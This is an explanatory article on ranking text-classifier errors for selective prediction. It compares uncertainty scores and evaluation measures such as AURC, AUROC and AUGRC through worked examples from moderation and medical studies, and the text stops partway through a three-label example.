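# Uncertainty scores for deep text classifiers compared: softmax response, entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and density-based distances

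## The task: ranking a text classifier's predictions by their risk of error

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as toxic or harmless for a comment, or one of twenty topics for a newsgroup message. An uncertainty score is a number given to each prediction that should be high when the label is likely to be wrong. Its main use here is selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only when the score is below a threshold, and the remaining texts go to a person or get no answer. Researchers have proposed many such scores. Some need almost no extra computation and others need several times as much as the classifier itself, but the scores that need more don't always rank errors better.

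These classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language software. A developer adapts each one to a single labelling task. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google in *BERT*. Such models process a whole text at once and do not generate text. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, attribute their continued popularity mostly to low running costs and note that many production systems still use the original BERT. Large generative models can do the same work, though not necessarily better. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared several systems on 435 news-site comments by AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. A fine-tuned BERT variant scored 0.95, and a general model with 120 billion parameters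 scored 0.81. The BERT variant's training labels included those of the test comments, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### From a text to a label

To process the comment "Nobody asked you, clown.", BERT's software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models. Twelve successive layers then update each token's vector using information from all the other tokens. After the last layer, the classification token's vector represents the whole text and is called the hidden representation.

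The classification layer turns that vector into a prediction. It holds one row of weights per label, and multiplying each row by the hidden representation gives that label's raw number, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for toxic and 0.5 for harmless. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the predicted label is "toxic".

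The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to fill them in, which produced the base model. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a classification layer with random weights and then adjusts all the weights on labelled examples of the task. Two fine-tuning runs from the same base model produce somewhat different classifiers if the new layer starts with different random weights and the examples come in a different order.

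Dropout is also part of training, and at each step it sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero. This keeps the network from depending on any one of them, which reduces overfitting (learning the training examples too literally). Devlin and colleagues used a dropout probability of 0.1 throughout. A transformer has many dropout layers. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) lists one after the embedding layer (where tokens become vectors), one in each attention head (the components that pass information between tokens), and one just before the classification layer. After training, the software normally switches all of them off, so the same text always gets the same probabilities.

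### Answering selectively

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the usual definitions for deep networks. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a selection rule that accepts or withholds each prediction by comparing a score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the rule accepts the prediction, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

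Suppose, for example, that a forum receives 1,000 posts a day and its moderators can read 100 of them. The classifier labels all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong. The operator sorts the posts by uncertainty score, sends the 100 most uncertain to the moderators and keeps the classifier's labels for the other 900. Coverage is 90%, and the threshold is the score that separates the two groups. Selective risk depends on how many of the 80 errors are among the 100 posts sent to the moderators. A random score would put about 8 there, leaving about 72 errors among the other 900 posts, or 8%, which is the same as the classifier's overall error rate. A score that puts 50 there leaves 30, or 3.3%. A perfect score puts all 80 there, along with 20 correctly labelled posts, and leaves no errors among the 900.

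*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied this arrangement with review capacities from 0.1% to 20% of comments. If moderators are always right, as the paper assumes for simplicity, the system's accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy plus the reviewed share times the error rate among reviewed posts. For the middle case above, that gives 92% + 10% × 50% = 97%. The system can therefore be improved in two separate ways, by using a better classifier or by choosing better which posts to review.

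Moderation queues are commonly sorted by predicted toxicity instead of uncertainty. This puts a post with a toxicity probability of 0.99 at the top, although its label is very likely right, whereas sorting by uncertainty starts with posts near 0.50. On Wikipedia comments, Kivlichan and colleagues found that switching from the toxicity queue to the uncertainty queue raised the combined AUROC of classifier and moderators by more than any change of model did. At high review capacities, however, the toxicity queue caught more errors per reviewed comment, probably because the classifiers produced more false positives than false negatives.

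An operator can also set the error rate that the forum will tolerate and accept whatever coverage results. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the usual one-number summary of a score's performance.

In moderation, withholding a prediction usually means sending the post to a person, as *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out. Operators of large language models face the same choice, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate from a language model's output when a case should go to a human. The same definitions of coverage and selective risk apply.

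### Ranking, calibration and inputs from elsewhere

Selective prediction uses only the order of the scores to choose which predictions to withhold. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this point to defend softmax outputs, which critics had called unreliable as probabilities. They argue that the scores only need to rank predictions coherently.

Calibration is a different property from ranking quality. A classifier is well calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A classifier can have one of these properties and completely lack the other, as five invented predictions show (confidence here is one minus uncertainty).

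| Post | Predicted label | Confidence A | Confidence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Confidence A is badly calibrated, because it averages 0.97 while only 60% of the labels are right. But it ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, so withholding the two least confident predictions removes all the errors. Confidence B matches the observed accuracy exactly but does not help decide which posts a moderator should read.

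Standard calibration methods do little for selective prediction. Any adjustment that keeps the order of the scores sends the same posts to the moderators. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. With two labels it cannot change the order, because the higher probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three or more labels it can reorder some predictions, but the effect is small. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested this on photographs with three networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration each time but barely changed the distance to a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. Their networks classified images, but the argument about order holds for any classifier.

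An operator still needs calibrated probabilities to read a confidence of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance of error, or to weigh the harm of a wrongful removal against that of a missed insult. But calibration is a separate requirement from ranking, and a measurement of one is weak evidence about the other. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a traditional measure of probability quality, did not correlate well with the combined performance of classifier and moderators.

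People also confuse ranking errors with out-of-domain detection, which means spotting inputs from a different source than the training data. In an experiment that shows the difference, Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and then ran it on comments from news sites. The change of domain lowered its AUROC for toxicity from 0.97 to 0.78, but 96% of its labels on the news comments were still correct. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since only about 2.5% of the news comments are toxic and labeling them all "harmless" would be slightly more accurate. A detector that flagged every news comment as out-of-domain would be flawless at its own task, but it wouldn't help a moderator find the 4% of news comments that BERT mislabeled.

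A classifier also makes errors on texts that closely resemble its training data, so Vazhentsev and colleagues regard finding errors as the harder of the two problems.

### Ambiguous posts and unfamiliar posts

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous or noisy data. Suppose someone writes "Nice work, genius" under a photograph of a badly hung shelf. Half of the annotators call it toxic, and half take it as teasing between friends. The classifier's training data already held many similar remarks with similarly divided labels, so adding more would not reduce the uncertainty.

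Now suppose someone posts "How you dey, my guy?", a friendly greeting in Nigerian Pidgin, on a forum whose classifier was trained only on American comments. The post is unambiguous, and any Pidgin speaker would label it at once. The classifier's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data, and a few hundred labelled Pidgin posts might well resolve it.

The classifier's output can differ greatly between the two posts. Training on divided labels pushes the probability for the shelf remark towards 0.5, which any sensible score will reflect. Training gives no such guidance for the Pidgin greeting, so the probability could be anything, including 0.95 for the wrong label. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that classifiers can learn statistical links between toxicity labels and particular words or features of dialect, and then make confident mistakes on harmless posts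 that contain them. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* addresses a related case, code-mixed writing, in which people combine two languages in one sentence. Its method runs a plain English version and a code-mixed version of the same content through the moderation system and sends the case to review if the resulting actions differ.

Comparing several versions of a classifier is one way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If three versions all give the shelf remark a toxicity probability of 0.5, their predictions are uncertain but consistent. If they give the greeting 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but the predictions differ, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify it.

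Training on divided labels should produce a probability near 0.5, but not every system does this. Yadav audited a commercial general-purpose model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, using it without fine-tuning on 142,658 comments. The model's uncertainty had practically no correlation (−0.04) with disagreement among human raters, yet it was the best available signal for deciding which automatic decisions were risky enough to escalate. Specialist toxicity classifiers tracked the raters' disagreement better. A score can therefore be good at detecting either disagreement or risky decisions and poor at detecting the other.

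Ambiguity also limits what any score can achieve, because when two labels are almost equally likely for a text, no score can show which one it received. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall from a perfect ranking into five parts: noise in the labels, limits of the classifier, errors in the ranking itself, the small size of test sets, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. Changing the score mainly affects the ranking errors. Reducing the others requires cleaner labels, a stronger model or more data.

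Errors cluster among ambiguous texts near the boundary between labels and among texts unlike the training data. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, argue that softmax probabilities mostly reflect ambiguity, while distances from the training data mostly reflect how unfamiliar a text is. If they are right, the best score should depend on the mix of errors in a dataset, and a comparison on one dataset may not carry over to another.

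Common uncertainty scores fall into four families. Single-pass softmax scores use the probabilities from one ordinary run of the classifier. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps dropout switched on, runs the classifier on the same text several times and uses the average or spread of the resulting probabilities. Deep ensembles use the average or spread across several separately trained copies of the classifier, so they need several times as much training and storage. Density-based scores measure how far a text's hidden representation lies from those of the training texts, without using the probabilities.

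## Measuring whether a score puts the errors last

A softmax score lies between 0 and 1, while a distance from the training data can run into the thousands, so their values can't be compared directly. An evaluator instead ranks the same labelled test examples by each score and looks at where the classifier's errors fall in each ranking. Several measures reduce those positions to a single number. Which uncertainty score comes out best can depend on the measure, and papers sometimes compute measures of the same name differently.

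### Ten predictions from most to least certain

Suppose a classifier labels ten test posts, and an evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least certain. The predictions in positions 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. The evaluator accepts only the most certain prediction, then the top two, and so on, and calculates the selective risk each time.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Newest label | Errors so far | Selective risk |
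|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% to 50% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | wrong | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 70% | right | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 80% | right | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | 90% | wrong | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 3 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage. It can fall as coverage grows, as it does here between 60% and 80%, because the added predictions are correct and the number of accepted errors stays at one.

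AURC is the mean of the ten selective risks. They add up to 0.957, so AURC is 0.096. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk when an operator picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

A perfect ranking would put the three errors in positions 8, 9 and 10. Its selective risks would be zero up to the seventh prediction and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an AURC of 0.065. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the classifier still makes its three errors at full coverage. A random ranking has an expected selective risk of 0.30 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30. Normalised AURC puts the observed value of 0.096 on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1: (0.30 − 0.096) / (0.30 − 0.065) = 0.87. A score that ranks worse than chance gets a negative value.

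Two other measures count pairs. Three errors and seven correct predictions form 21 mixed pairs, and the score orders 19 of them properly. It gets two wrong, because the error in position 6 looks more certain than the correct predictions in positions 7 and 8. AUROC is the share of mixed pairs in the right order, here 19/21 or 0.90. (The AUROC figures for toxicity earlier compared toxic with harmless comments. Here the two groups are errors and correct predictions.)

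Reversed pair proportion, which Xin and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides the number of misordered pairs by the square of the number of predictions. Here that is 2/100 = 0.02, and lower is better. Most of the 100 combinations pair two correct predictions, two errors or a prediction with itself, which a score cannot misorder. The measure therefore depends on accuracy as well as order. If no scores tie, it equals (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate, which here is 2/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.02.

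### Sums, means and other conventions

Several text papers add up the selective risks without dividing by their number. For the ten predictions, that gives 0.96 instead of 0.096. The 2022 comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues describes the curve as a cumulative sum of loss, and its figures support that reading. For one MC dropout score, it reports 13.97 on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), 12.90 on SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and 44.35 on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). These figures can't be means of error rates, which never exceed 1. They don't fit as percentages either, because an AURC of 44% would be worse than withholding at random unless the classifier got more than 44% of its labels wrong.

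Dividing the sum by the number of test inputs gives the mean. The public validation sets of MRPC, SST-2 and CoLA hold 408, 872 and 1,043 examples. If these were the test sets, the means are 0.034, 0.015 and 0.043, so the MRPC mean is more than twice the SST-2 mean even though their sums are almost equal. The reversed pair proportions in the same comparison, such as 1.68 on MRPC, are evidently percentages, because this proportion cannot exceed 0.25.

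The choice of sum or mean does not change which score performs best within one test set, and it cancels out of normalised AURC. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) again defines the area as a cumulative sum but reports normalised values, which readers can compare without knowing the size of the test set.

Smaller differences in calculation also change the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the curve's width, which would give 0.090 for the ten predictions. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes the plain mean and gives predictions with equal scores the risk expected if their order were random. Without a rule for ties, the result depends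 on the order of the test file.

The range of coverages matters more. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published AURC of 0.311, but the original had not stated its range. Some of the original's figures were consistent with an area that stopped at 73.7% coverage and others were not, so the reproduction had to compute the comparison with and without that cutoff.

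### Accuracy and ranking in one number

AURC depends on how many errors the classifier makes as well as where the score ranks them. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 can mean a perfect ranking for one classifier and a random ranking for another. On a large test set, a perfect ranking has an AURC of *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the error rate. With 30% errors that comes to 0.050, about the same as a random ranking gives for a classifier with 5% errors.

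AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its errors. This does no harm when comparing scores on one fixed classifier, because the errors are the same for every score, but it misleads when a method retrains the classifier. Suppose a new training penalty cuts the error rate from 10% to 8% and leaves the ranking no better than before. AURC falls, so in a table that shows only AURC, the uncertainty score appears to have improved when only the predicted labels have. A penalty can also lower accuracy, as Vazhentsev and colleagues warn in their 2022 comparison, and AURC may then hide a real improvement in ranking. Deep ensembles and MC dropout have the same problem to a lesser degree, because averaging several predictions changes some of the labels.

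Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed excess AURC as a remedy. It subtracts a perfect ranking's AURC from the score's own, which leaves 0.096 − 0.065 = 0.031 in the ten-prediction example. A perfect ranking then gets zero for every classifier, but the upper end of the scale still depends on the error rate. A random ranking for the classifier with 5% errors has an excess AURC of 0.049, almost the same as the 0.050 of a ranking for the classifier with 30% errors that covers four-fifths of the distance from random to perfect.

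Cattelan and Silva introduced normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The ten predictions would score 0.13 on this scale. The 2025 medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues reverses the scale, as this text does. Normalising removes the effect of the classifier's overall error rate, which answers the complaint about retraining. But accuracy then needs to be reported too, because a method that ranks its errors very well and makes twice as many of them is seldom the better choice.

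Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives great weight to errors among the most certain predictions. Normalising does not remove this weighting. With ten predictions ranked from most to least certain, an error in position 1 enters all ten selective risks and adds 0.293 to AURC, while an error in position 10 adds 0.010. The weight also rises unevenly. Moving an error from position 10 to position 9 raises AURC by 0.011, while moving one from position 2 to position 1 raises it by 0.100.

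As a result, a classifier can have a better AURC than another while being worse in both respects. In the invented example below, classifier B makes more errors than classifier A and puts a smaller share of its mixed pairs in the right order, yet it scores better on both AURC and normalised AURC.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors, out of 10 | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
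| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| Normalised AURC (higher is better) | −0.61 | 0.18 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The last row shows the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones, so it is the share of all incoming posts that end up as undetected errors. AUGRC averages that share over all coverages. For the original ten predictions, with errors at 6, 9 and 10, the generalised risk is 0 up to the fifth prediction, then 0.1 three times, then 0.2 and 0.3. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.065, which matches the perfect ranking's AURC only by coincidence. Moving an error one place towards the certain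 end now adds 0.01 to the area, wherever the error is in the ranking.

AUGRC also equals (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)². The first term is the proportion of reversed pairs, 0.02 in the example, and the second is 0.045. AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays the same.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and the three best scores changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the entropy from MC dropout had a better AURC than a score with higher accuracy and better ranking. A few very confident errors among the 446 caused this, and those photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Text datasets have wrong labels too, so the same problem probably arises there, but the benchmark included no text and doesn't show how often changing the metric would change a comparison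 of text classifiers.

Later work has not settled which area to use. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues cite the objection but keep AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024, published at a conference in 2025). They show that AURC equals an average of the errors with weights that depend only on rank. On a large test set, an error has weight −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of predictions that look less certain. An error in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, and one at the edge of the most certain 1% has weight 4.6. The average weight is 1. The formula makes the heavier weight on confident errors explicit but does not justify it. Such weights could suit an operator who answers only the safest few cases, but they suit a forum less well if it keeps the classifier's label on 90% of posts and cares equally about every mistake among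 them.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which compares scores for finding rare diseases, argues that reporting AUGRC after AUROC adds no independent evidence when two scores rank the output of one predictor. Accuracy is then the same for both scores, which makes AUGRC a rescaled AUROC, so the same score comes out best on both measures. AUGRC is useful mainly when a method changes the classifier and therefore its accuracy.

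### How far the measures agree in practice

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, checked how well the measures agree on real text. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones, using five different splits of the data into training and test sets. They then compared the measures by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures put every pair of results in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. One of their measures is macro-F1 after withholding the least certain 5% of predictions. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes of F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds.

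| Measures compared | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised AURC and AUROC | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Normalised AURC and AURC | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Normalised AURC and macro-F1 after withholding 5% | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| AUROC and macro-F1 after withholding 5% | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Normalised AURC and AUROC agree well in every language. Khallaf and Sharoff recommend AUROC as the primary measure, partly because it correlated somewhat better with the other selective measures than the next-best measure did. Calibration error was practically unrelated to normalised AURC (correlations from −0.19 to 0.03), which fits the earlier argument that calibration and ranking are separate properties.

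AURC agrees only weakly with its normalised version, which is odd because, for one classifier and one test set, the normalised version is just a rescaling of AURC. The agreement is probably weak partly because the correlations pool the folds. With ten scores and five folds, 82% of the pairs compare results from different folds, where the classifiers have different error rates.

The raw AURC values also look wrong. They run from 0.72 to 0.95, which is far too low for the sum in the paper's printed formula and far too high for a mean error rate, given that macro-F1 averaged 0.83. Many would make sense as mean accuracies, or one minus AURC. In French, for instance, a hybrid score has a raw value of 0.95, which would mean an AURC of 0.05. With the error rate of about 12% implied by the classifier's reported recall, that gives a normalised value of about 0.63, matching the one printed in the paper.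 Higher raw values would then be better, contrary to the paper's description. Not every value fits this explanation, so the correlations with raw AURC are best set aside.

The low figures for macro-F1 after withholding 5% should be discounted less. This metric measures the quality of the remaining labels, which depends heavily on how good the classifier was in that fold, so pooling the folds would weaken its correlation with any pure measure of ranking. But there is also a more basic reason to expect disagreement.

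### When only 5 or 10% goes to review

Coverages from 90% to 100% make up only a tenth of the width of the whole curve, but an operator who can withhold at most 10% of predictions uses only that tenth. In the forum with 1,000 posts a day, 80 wrong labels and moderators who can read 100 posts, suppose score P puts 50 errors among the 100 least certain posts and scatters the other 30 evenly over the remaining 900. Score Q puts 40 errors among the 100 least certain posts and the other 40 among the next 200.

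| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 reviewed posts | 50 | 40 |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| AURC | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Score Q does much better than score P on all three summary measures, and it would also do better on AUGRC, since both scores rank the same classifier's predictions. The forum should still use score P, because score Q's advantage lies at coverages below about 85%, where the moderators would have to read more posts than they can.

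*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports such a conflict in an experiment with MC dropout, and describes how a method that leads at 50 to 70% coverage but trails at 80% can still have the better area under the curve. The 2025 medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues restricts its main results to the first half of rejections, on the grounds that withholding more than 50% is rarely an option. In predicting hospital deaths, hybrid scores led over the full curve, but MC dropout was slightly ahead over the first half, with a normalised AURC of 0.49 against 0.47. Even 50% is a high rejection rate for most moderation teams.

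The direct remedy is to report selective risk at the coverages an operator might use. *ShiftGuard* reports it at 50, 70, 80 and 90% coverage, alongside AURC. For a forum with little review capacity, 90, 95 and 99% would be more informative. Plotting the risk-coverage curves also helps by showing where they cross.

These measures treat all errors alike. If removing a harmless joke does less harm than leaving up a threat, two scores can have identical risk-coverage curves and very different consequences. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC and excess AURC, and the proof covers any measure that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers, including AUROC, reversed pair proportion and AUGRC in its usual form. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept other error functions, so an evaluator can give the missed threat a larger loss, but someone has to decide how much larger.

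### Few errors and few training runs

The precision of all these measures depends mainly on the number of errors in the test set, and an accurate classifier makes few. In the forum example, if each of the 80 errors had an independent chance of landing among the reviewed posts, the counts of 50 and 40 would each vary by about 4 or 5 from day to day. The gap of 10 is only about one and a half times the random variation in the difference, so one day's posts could not establish that score P is better.

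AURC is especially sensitive to faulty test labels because it gives the most weight to errors ranked near the top. If a test set of 400 texts has 20 errors, all ranked last, normalised AURC and AUROC are both 1. If one of those 20 is really a correct prediction with a faulty label, and the score rightly ranks it first, normalised AURC falls to 0.67 and AUROC to 0.95. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of AURC is in general biased on finite samples, though the bias disappears as the test set grows.

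Results also vary with training, because fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed make different errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained five models per dataset for most tasks in their 2025 medical study. The standard deviation of normalised AURC across the five models was 0.01 to 0.03 for predicting hospital deaths (260,195 records) but 0.10 to 0.24 for detecting depression from social media posts (224 records). On the depression dataset, the scores' averages ranged only from −0.06 to 0.24, so the best score, at 0.24 ± 0.20, may well have come first by chance.

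Khallaf and Sharoff also had few errors to rank. An English test fold held about 350 sentences and, judging by the reported recall, fewer than 40 errors. On the English data, softmax response had a mean normalised AURC of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28 over the five folds. The best uncertainty score reached 0.51, but its difference from softmax response was not statistically significant.

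An evaluator can compute AURC in each cross-validation fold and average the results, or pool all the predictions and compute it once. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* notes that the two results can differ appreciably. It calibrated the folds' probabilities with different temperatures, so a confidence of 0.9 did not mean the same thing in every fold. Pooling could cause more trouble for distances from the training data, because each fold's classifier has its own hidden representation.

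If every seed uses the same test set, a standard deviation over seeds leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test set. Bootstrapping estimates this uncertainty by drawing many new test sets of the original size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputing the measure on each. Traub and colleagues used 500 such samples, averaged each result over several training runs (five for most datasets) and ran significance tests across the samples. Those tests overstate significance because 500 resamples of one test set are not 500 independent observations. With enough resamples, almost any small difference would look significant.

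Computing the areas for both scores on the same resamples and taking an interval for their difference avoids this. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports areas of 0.317 and 0.343 for two scores on the rarest diseases, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.037 to −0.017. On another dataset the areas were 0.061 and 0.056. The interval there ran from −0.004 to +0.012, which includes zero, so the paper calls that comparison a tie.

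## Scores from one forward pass: softmax response, margin and entropy

Labelling a text already produces a probability for every label, and three common uncertainty scores use nothing else. With the probabilities of K labels sorted from highest to lowest as p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the scores are:

- Softmax response (SR): 1 − p₁
- Margin: 1 − (p₁ − p₂)
- Entropy: −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

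SR is the total probability of the labels that the classifier did not choose. The margin compares only the chosen label and the runner-up. Many papers use the gap p₁ − p₂ itself, which is large for confident predictions. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. Entropy depends on the whole distribution. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share. For the comment with probabilities of 0.82 for toxic and 0.18 for harmless, SR is 0.18, the margin score is 0.36 and entropy is 0.47 (with natural logarithms).

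Geifman and El-Yaniv named softmax response in 2017, but they describe the method as neural-network folklore and credit earlier papers on rejecting inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already tested the same score, the highest softmax probability, on images, text and speech. Their text classifiers were small networks without pre-training, yet the score separated errors from correct predictions fairly well on all four text classification tasks.

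| Task | Labels | Error rate | AUROC | Mean top probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup messages | 15 | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Reuters news stories | 6 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reuters news stories | 40 | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |

They also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals a constant minus the entropy. Its results correlated highly with those of the top probability. The margin has a separate history in active learning, where a program picks the examples that people should label next. Vazhentsev and colleagues call it "Delta" in their 2025 medical study and cite a 2005 paper on recognising plankton for the margin.

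Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax response works, but they offered an intuition from a network that reads handwritten digits. In its second-to-last layer, the active neurons responded much more strongly on average to images the network correctly labelled "8" than to images it wrongly labelled "8". The network computes its logits from those responses, so a weak match to the learned patterns tends to give a lower top probability.

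### Two labels, one ranking

With only two labels, the choice among these scores makes no difference to selective prediction. If p is the higher probability, which is at least 0.5, SR is 1 − p and the margin score is 1 − (p − (1 − p)) = 2(1 − p), twice SR. Entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above 0.5. All three scores therefore fall as p rises, so they sort any set of texts in the same order.

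All three scores must therefore give the same value for every measure that depends only on the order: AURC, normalised AURC, AUROC, AUGRC and the selective risk at any coverage. The proof needs only two probabilities that add up to one, so it also covers probabilities averaged over several runs or classifiers. Calibration error can still differ, because it depends on the scores' values.

Readers can use this to check published results. If a table for a two-label task shows different ranking results for SR and entropy, something other than the quality of the scores caused the difference. Very small gaps can come from rounding. A computer may store a top probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1, which gives many texts the same SR of zero even though their entropies still differ slightly. A larger gap suggests that the scores came from different classifiers or test sets, or that someone sorted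 one of them in the wrong direction.

Khallaf and Sharoff's results on simple and complex sentences pass the check, because SR and entropy have the same mean and standard deviation of normalised AURC in all five languages (the mean is 0.35 in Arabic and 0.26 in French, for example). One of their other measures, an area that stops before full coverage, differs by 0.01 between the two scores in Arabic. The calibration errors also differ, at 0.15 for SR and 0.24 for entropy in English, because Khallaf and Sharoff turn each score into a confidence by normalising it and subtracting the result from one.

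The 2025 medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues covers six tasks, each with two labels. Its results pass the check on five tasks and fail it on one. The values below are normalised AURC.

| Task | SR | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, from essays | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Depression, from social media posts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anxiety, from letters | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
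| Anxiety, from picture descriptions | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Anxiety, from comments on the pandemic | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hospital deaths, first half of rejections | 0.38 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Hospital deaths, full curve | 0.55 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The mental health rows cover the first half of rejections, but the three scores also agree on the full curve. For hospital deaths, the gap of 0.65 is far too large to come from rounding or chance differences between training runs, since the standard deviations are only 0.01. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the gap.

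A reversed sign is the most likely explanation. Margin and entropy agree with each other, as they should, and both rank worse than chance, as a good score does when sorted backwards. The size of the result also fits, since the reported accuracy of 84% and SR's own two results imply that a reversed SR ranking would score between about −0.2 and −0.3 over the first half, and the table has −0.27. The paper's text also mixes up directions. It states that smaller entropy means more uncertainty, and its formula for the margin is the gap itself, which shrinks as uncertainty grows. Until someone traces the error, the safest reading is that entropy and margin would have scored the same as SR on this task, and that the negative figures are not evidence that entropy fails on medical records.

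### Three or more labels

With a third label, the three scores can rank the same messages in three different orders. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into hockey, baseball and politics and gives the following probabilities, from highest to lowest.

| Message | Probabilities | SR | Margin score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
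| C | 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

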